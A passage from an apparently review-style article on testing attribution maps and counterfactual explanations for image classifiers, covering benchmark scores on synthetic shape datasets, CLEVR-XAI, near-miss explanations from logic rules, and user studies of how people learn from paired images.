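| Integrated Gradients, single image | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, pair | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLift, single image | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepLift, pair | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
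| Grad-CAM, single image | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM, pair | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pixel difference | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All five methods that Eckstein and colleagues adapted scored higher with image pairs than with single images on every dataset. Some of the single-image maps scored worse than random maps, which can happen when a map ranks the wrong region highest and the right one last.

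The pixel difference does as well as most of the paired methods on three of the datasets, so most of the improvement there comes from having the second image. The generator changes so little in these simple pictures that almost any change matters to the classifier. On Synapses, where the generator evidently changes more than the classifier uses, DeepLift with pairs scores 0.79 and the pixel difference scores 0.63.

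These scores come from a network design called VGG. With a ResNet on Disc-B, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.26 to 0.98, and the pixel difference again matched it. Eckstein and colleagues left out ResNets for Disc-A because none they trained could tell even from odd better than chance.

### When the class depends on a missing shape

In January 2025, Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke released the missing-shape images in *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B* for testing explanation methods. The release includes a trained classifier, so researchers can compare attribution maps of the same network.

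An image with a triangle and a square might belong to the class "no circle". An attribution map can't highlight the missing circle, and no particular patch of background is where it should have been. Eckstein and colleagues say that ordinary attribution methods often highlight every object in such an image, which tells the user little.

Pairing an image with an altered version from another class specifies which two classes the attribution map should distinguish. For example, an image in the class "no circle" may contain a triangle and a square. To translate it into the class "no triangle", the generator can turn the triangle into a circle. Copying the triangle back restores the original class, so the map should highlight the triangle. If the new class is "no square", the generator can turn the square into a circle, and the map should highlight the square. The same image therefore has two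 correct maps, one showing why it is "no circle" rather than "no triangle" and the other why it is "no circle" rather than "no square".

The low scores of single-image maps on Disc-B don't prove that the maps are wrong. A map that highlights both shapes may accurately describe a network that checks for both. It loses points because the translated image already contains the square, so copying the square back has no effect.

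Disc-B isn't a pure test of absence either. Every image shows exactly two of the three shapes, so the images with no circle are the same ones that show a triangle and a square. A network could learn the class by detecting those two shapes, without checking for a circle. A stricter dataset would use the rule "contains no circle" and let the number and kind of other shapes vary. The near miss for a positive image would be the same image with a circle added somewhere in the background. A map of this pair would highlight the spot where the circle appeared, although the circle could have been added in any other empty spot.

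Disc-A has a similar problem. Removing any one triangle from an image with three changes the class, so no triangle matters more than the others. Pairing an image of three triangles with an image of two lets the map highlight the triangle that was removed. But a viewer who saw only this pair might conclude that the rule is "at least three triangles". Further pairs, such as an image of four triangles and an image of three, are needed to suggest that the rule depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even.

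### From cycle-GANs to QuAC

The original method needs a separate cycle-GAN for every pair of classes. Ten digits require 45, and 100 classes would require 4,950. Eckstein and colleagues trained 64 in all, and each took about five days on one graphics card. *DAPI*, the data page for a 2022 version, adds image sets such as horses and zebras, and a comparison with an earlier method that swaps features between two real images.

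The latest version is called QuAC, after the title of *Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals* (December 2024) by Funke Lab, a research group at the Janelia Research Campus. QuAC replaces the many cycle-GANs with a StarGAN, a single generator for all the classes. Funke Lab's tutorial *Training from a YAML file* shows this using Disc-B.

The final image also differs because QuAC, according to Funke Lab's *Glossary*, combines the original with the generated image to find a minimal change that alters the class. The result is a counterfactual explanation as defined earlier.

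QuAC tries several attribution methods on each image, keeps the one with the best score and ranks the images by that score, as Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results* explains. This helps a biologist who wants clear examples, but the top-ranked examples will make the method look better than it is on a typical image.

Funke Lab also tested QuAC on artificial pictures of cells, where the true differences between classes are known. The lab's *Example gallery* reports that QuAC's changes were generally in line with those differences, though sometimes "in surprising ways". It gives no figures, so it's hard to say how often QuAC would miss a difference that nobody knew about.

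### Checking maps against known positions

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) took another approach that needs no generated pairs. It used 10,000 CLEVR scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects, and a network that answers questions about them. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the relevant object is that sphere, and the program that drew the scene gives the exact pixels it covers. Another question about the same scene can concern a different object, so a map that highlights every object will do badly.

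CLEVR-XAI has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting, comparing or spatial relations. Arras and colleagues score each map in two ways:

- Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the relevant pixels.
- Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that are relevant, where K is the number of relevant pixels.

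If the sphere covers 5% of the image, a map that gives every pixel the same score has a mass accuracy of 0.05.

Arras and colleagues compared ten methods. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, generally did best. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also did well, while Grad-CAM and Deconvnet were by far the worst. On the tests with the most narrowly defined targets, LRP's mass accuracy was at least 0.11 higher than that of Integrated Gradients.

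The ranking should be read with some caution. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark itself, so the results show each method at its best. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with a black baseline, and did best with a baseline of the average colour. Samek also helped to develop LRP, according to BIFOLD, his research institute in Berlin.

Grad-CAM ranked differently in the two studies, so a method's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. It was among the worst methods on CLEVR-XAI but the best single-image method on Disc-B, and when used with image pairs it was the best of all methods on both Disc datasets. Its maps are coarse, which may matter less when one large shape decides the class than when the target is a small sphere among ten objects.

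CLEVR-XAI's scoring is based on the assumption that the network relies on the relevant object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, where only the object can reveal the answer. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on these questions, which suggests that the network also relies on the target object for other questions. For simple questions, they compared the methods only on the 98.2% that the network answered correctly.

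Absent objects cause difficulties here too. If the answer to "Is there a red cube?" is no, then nothing in the image matches the description. For complex questions, one definition of "relevant" works backwards through the question's steps to the last one that some objects passed, such as being red. In effect, it marks the objects that came close to matching. This seems sensible, but Arras and colleagues acknowledge that relevance has no unique definition for complex questions, so they report results for several.

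### Changes that don't matter

A generator may change more of an image than necessary. If it darkens the whole image while turning a triangle into a circle, either change could have flipped the label. Copying the triangle back into the darkened image partly settles which one did. If this alone restores the original class, the classifier could recognise that class without the original brightness.

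Standard methods for making the second image in a pair use the classifier's gradients to adjust the pixels. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) explains that these methods tend to flip the label with changes too small to see. Eckstein and colleagues' generator is less likely to do this because it doesn't train against the classifier.

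The opposite risk is that the generator changes too little. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that such generators often learn only some of the variation in their training images. If a generator never changes a feature that the classifier uses, no attribution map made from its image pairs can reveal that feature.

In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers translated images of synapses from one neurotransmitter class to another and kept a feature only if it appeared in both directions. For example, translating a synapse that releases GABA into one that releases acetylcholine brightened the cleft, the gap between the two cells, and the reverse translation darkened it. To check the features against real images, people who did not know the predicted classes outlined the clefts and other structures in 222 of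 them, and acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts.

This is good evidence that the generator didn't introduce the difference. The check covered only three of the six neurotransmitters, and so three of the 15 possible pairs. Another result, that glutamate synapses have larger vesicles than GABA synapses, comes from a test that treats vesicles from the same synapse as independent. If they aren't, the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

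### Hybrids unlike any training image

Arras and colleagues object to any test that alters images, because a network may respond unpredictably to images unlike those it was trained on. The hybrids reduce this problem but don't remove it. The copied part comes from a matching image, and Eckstein and colleagues fill small gaps in the mask and blur its edges. They argue that a generated partner produces fewer visible flaws than a real image of the other class, whose objects and background may not line up.

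However, the DAC score includes hybrids of every size, and some will contain a shape that is half triangle and half circle, unlike anything in the training images. A map could get a high score because such a shape happens to push the classifier towards the original class. Random maps score between 0.41 and 0.54, so pasting in arbitrary pieces doesn't generally restore the class quickly, but a particular map could still have this problem.

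### When the classifier has learned the wrong rule

The score measures how well a map describes the classifier, which may itself be wrong. In *The classifier*, Funke Lab warns that QuAC's explanations will be "at most as good as the classifier that they explain", and recommends a classifier that is at least almost as good as a person. Eckstein and colleagues write that the method can reveal at most a correlation between features and labels, not a true cause.

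That advice is reasonable for a biologist who wants to learn about synapses, but less useful for someone checking whether a model relies on a shortcut, which high accuracy can hide.

The second step of the method can even hide a shortcut. Suppose the rule is "contains a red triangle" but the classifier responds to anything red. If the generator turns the red triangle into a red square, a near-miss negative, the classifier still gives the positive label, so the researchers discard the pair that would have exposed the mistake. In the remaining pairs, the generator also changed the colour, and the maps for these pairs would highlight the triangle, as they would for a classifier that follows the rule.

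Eckstein and colleagues recognise that keeping only successful translations may bias the results, though their concern is which images the generator can handle. QuAC reports the share of generated images that the classifier assigns to the new class. A low share could mean that the generator is poor or that the classifier ignores what the generator changed. Someone who knows the rule can find out by checking the discarded images, where a clear red square would mean that the classifier was wrong.

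Copying a region also copies every property in it, so a high-scoring map of a class 1 scene in CLEVR-Hans could highlight the large cube without showing whether its grey colour mattered. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a similar limitation of heat maps of cancer tissue, and uses the altered images themselves as explanations. The 2025 paper on latent-space attacks instead measures how much named features changed between the two images, which requires a separate dataset describing those features.

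When a program draws the images, the dataset's maker needs no generator and can change one property at a time. The program can render the same scene twice, once with a grey cube and once with a red one, and leave the cylinder, lighting and background unchanged. Under the true rule, both scenes belong to class 1. If the classifier gives them different labels, it is using the cube's colour, and a map computed from this pair should highlight the cube.

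## Near misses shown to people as explanations

Two renderings of a scene that differ only in the colour of a cube can test an attribution map. A researcher could also show the pair to a person without a map, so that the explanation is a nearby example with a different outcome. The explanation works if the person learns from it either the rule or what the model does.

### Changing one condition of a learned rule

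Rabold et al. start from a rule that an inductive logic programming system has already learned. Their main example is a family tree of ten people and the rule that A is a grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B. The rule covers Ian and Kate because Ian is the father of Tom and Tom is the father of Kate. To explain this case, their algorithm, GENME, takes three steps:

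1. It replaces a condition with its opposite, such as "male" with "female". A person has to list the opposites beforehand.
2. It looks for pairs of people who satisfy the altered rule but not the original one. Here it finds four pairs of grandmothers and grandchildren.
3. It ranks the pairs by how many of the three people (Ian, Tom and Kate) it had to replace.

The closest pair is Jodie and Kate, which only replaces Ian with Jodie. The explanation is that Jodie, a female parent of Kate's parent Tom, is not Kate's grandfather. This refutes the over-general hypothesis that a grandfather is any parent of a parent. Replacing "parent" with "child" in both places gives four more near misses, including one in which Mat is Ian's grandson. In total, GENME accepts as near misses 8 of the 96 pairs that are not a grandfather and grandchild.

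Sometimes the ranking eliminates most of the candidates. In another test, a file counted as irrelevant if the same folder held a newer file of the same type. When GENME changed "older" to "newer", 68 of the 80 candidate files qualified as near misses, and the ranking then reduced them to one. GENME can also only select existing examples, so in a sparse collection the nearest miss may not be very near.

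### What people say is helpful

Rabold et al. asked 73 people to compare four kinds of explanation, two at a time, for "grandfather" and for a version of Winston's arch with a wedge on top. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind conveyed the general concept and what the concept excludes, with a separate rating for each. The first two columns of figures in the table show roughly how often each kind won its comparisons, calculated from the published shares.

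| Explanation | Comparisons won: grandfather | Arch | General concept: grandfather | Arch | What is excluded: grandfather | Arch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | 86% | 60% | 4.97 | 4.45 | 2.95 | 3.25 |
| Positive example | 74% | 90% | 4.52 | 4.70 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Near miss | 34% | 36% | 2.93 | 2.70 | 4.30 | 3.95 |
| Far miss | 6% | 16% | 2.19 | 2.36 | 3.67 | 3.82 |

People usually preferred a rule or a positive example to a near miss, but thought the near miss was best for showing what the concept excludes. When they could choose two explanations, the most popular pair was a positive example and a near miss for the arch, and the rule and a positive example for "grandfather".

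The "far misses" weren't very far. The far miss for "grandfather" was Mat, whom GENME classifies as a near miss. The far miss for the arch had touching pillars, like the near miss, and also a brick on top instead of a wedge. This may be why the arch's near and far misses got such similar ratings.

Rabold et al. suggest that near misses can help people avoid false positives, but their study didn't test this because participants didn't have to classify anything. They presumably knew what a grandfather is, and imagined explaining the concept to a friend from another culture. Their answers are opinions about teaching and may not match what a learner would gain.

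Closeness doesn't seem to guarantee good ratings either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The ratings correlated only weakly with standard automatic measures, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original case, and the correlations varied between datasets. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, though, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

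### Feeding aliens with the closest or a "plausible" alternative

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured what people did as well as what they said. In their online game, players fed a pack of aliens with up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good diet made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink. The hidden rule was that growth increased with the number of leaves from plant 2, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect.

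After every second round, the game showed players a diet that would have worked better. One group saw the closest better diet, while the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to come from the data used to train the game's model. Suppose a player gave five leaves of plant 2 and three of plant 4. The closest better diet might remove a single leaf of plant 4, which makes the player's own diet a near miss. A diet from the training data might also change the amounts of plants 1 and 3, so the player couldn't tell which changes mattered.

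Kuhl and colleagues expected people shown the plausible diets to learn more. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74, after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. The group shown the closest diets had significantly larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant.

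The paper's title refers to "improved learning" from the closest explanations, but players who received them were no better at stating what they had learned. When asked which plants mattered, they classified an average of 2.85 of the five correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 2.5. A player who keeps making small corrections to a diet can end up with a large pack without working out the rule. The groups also gave similar ratings for how helpful the feedback was, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in play.

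This result may not apply to typical examples in general. The training data was sampled from a set that contained every combination of plants equally often, so although the "plausible" diets were farther from the player's choice, they were probably no more typical. The study also excluded players unevenly, removing 10 of 50 from the group shown the closest diets and 16 of 50 from the other. In a separate study, Kuhl and colleagues found that the closest diets helped compared with no explanation.

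### A small change in pixels may not be a near miss

Anyone can see and name a one-leaf change to a diet, but the smallest change that alters a network's label for a picture may be invisible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compared the changes made by four standard algorithms with those made by people. Both worked from 50 handwritten digits and 30 quick sketches that a network had misclassified, and the task was to edit each picture so that the network would label it correctly.

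People changed the digit pictures significantly more than three of the algorithms did. This was true even of the 21 participants told to make the smallest possible change, although they changed the pictures less than the 21 not given this instruction. The fourth algorithm, Revise, often made changes as large as people's. The network's average confidence in the correct digit was highest for the human edits, at 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the first three algorithms and 0.33 for Revise.

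The difference is clearer in the sketches. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels, and Revise found no solution. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people change meaningful parts and make the picture more like a typical member of the correct class.

Some of that typicality could come from the analysis. Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits of each picture before comparing them with the algorithms' versions, and an average of many drawings tends to look more typical than most of the individual drawings. Only five people edited the sketches. The participants were also trying to help a program, so their edits don't show which pictures would teach another person most.

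A minimal pixel change to a picture of a helicopter can be a valid counterfactual explanation of the network, since it alters the network's label. But the changed picture still shows a helicopter, so under the true rule neither picture is a negative, and neither can be a near miss. The closeness of a near miss also depends on the properties in the rule. Turning a large red triangle blue changes thousands of pixels but only one such property. The change must also be visible for a person to learn from it. Delzer and Bender similarly recommend that changes in counterfactual images not be too subtle and ideally affect a single concept.

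Delaney and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people drew objects for a program to recognise. When the program got a drawing wrong, people said they understood the program better if they were shown similar drawings from the correct class, but not if they were shown similar drawings from other classes. This fits the preference for positive examples in Rabold et al.'s study, but it too is based on how well people felt they understood.

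### Teaching people to tell two classes apart

The clearest gains in learning come from teaching people to recognise a class. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, used an image generator to turn a monarch butterfly into a viceroy, which looks very similar, while keeping the rest of the picture much the same. Their system represents a picture as a list of numbers, c, and shifts it by the average difference between the classes:

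new c = c + ω × (average of target class − average of original class).

The constant ω controls the size of the change. The generator then draws the picture again from the new numbers.

Three groups of ten people studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group studied ordinary, unpaired images. The other two watched videos in which a real image changed into an altered version made by either DIFFusion or the best competing method. A second test used two kinds of simulated black hole.

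| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Pairs from the best competing method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Pairs from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

People learned no more from the competing method's pairs than from unpaired images, so pairing images was evidently not enough. With the butterflies, the competing methods failed to add the black line across the viceroy's wing, the feature people most need to notice. The groups were small, but DIFFusion's advantage over unpaired images was statistically significant in both tests.

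The system can also teach people the wrong rule. When Chiquier and colleagues used it on photographs of two grasses, one from dry places and one from humid places, it changed the background more than the plant. Someone who studied these pairs could learn to recognise the habitat rather than the grass and still do well on ordinary photographs. A near miss, such as a photograph of the dry-climate grass in lush surroundings, would expose the mistake.

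*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) also found that the quality of the change matters. People learned to distinguish bird species better from altered images that paired matching body parts, such as one bird's head with another's. Their accuracy reached 82.1% in one comparison. However, the study deliberately used images on which its method matched parts better than competing methods did, so the advantage is probably smaller on typical images.

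It also seems to help if the contrast addresses a mistake the learner is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), an AI explained why its answer was better than another. People learned more when the other answer was the one they were predicted to choose (0.47 on the study's measure of learning) than when it was picked at random (0.41). The same reasoning supports choosing negatives that rule out plausible rival rules, although the explanations in this study were not near-miss images.

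### Noticing what a model uses

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could learn that a classifier relies on colour, which is different from learning to recognise a viceroy. It used drawings of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The position of the legs determined the animal, except in a narrow range where both were equally likely. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, and the trained network used this shortcut.

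Participants had to decide which of five attributes mattered to the network. One group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's output. Another saw rows of counterfactual images that gradually changed one animal into the other. The table shows how many people in each group judged each attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Image grid | Counterfactual images |
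|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Animal's colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of the blocks | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background colour | no | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The counterfactual images helped people find the colour shortcut but also led some to suspect the background. The overall difference was not significant. The generator had also changed the background, though only about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 decided that the background mattered.

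Sixt and colleagues also drew pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, to measure how much the network relied on that attribute, but they didn't show the pairs to the participants. The study would be worth repeating with these pairs as the explanation.

Some participants also treated a statistical tendency as a strict rule. They saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour couldn't matter. One counterexample refutes "every blue animal is a Peeky", but a network can still give colour some weight. Most people who reasoned this way missed the shortcut, so anyone showing them a near miss would need to explain whether it refutes a rule or illustrates a tendency.

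### Predicting a model and trusting it

Asking people to predict a model's output is the most direct test of whether they understand it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, did this with 236 people and an AI that estimated house prices. Participants saw either no explanation, the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual house, or a range of feature values that would have changed the estimate.

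When participants could see the AI's estimate and the explanation, those given ranges guessed the true price significantly better than those given no explanation, but those given a single counterfactual did not. In the next part, participants saw only a new house and had to predict the AI's estimate, and no kind of explanation helped significantly.

Röber and colleagues count the better price guesses as evidence of understanding, but people could also have guessed better by relying more on the AI's estimate, which they could see. In the last part of the study, people who had seen ranges chose the AI's estimate over their own more often, at least when they had full information about the house. That was usually a good choice because the AI tended to be more accurate, but people could make it without knowing how the AI works.

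Delaney and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. With a simulated drink-driving app, people who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions on new cases better than people who saw causal explanations or none. With a simulated app for insulin doses, counterfactual explanations did not improve people's knowledge, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.
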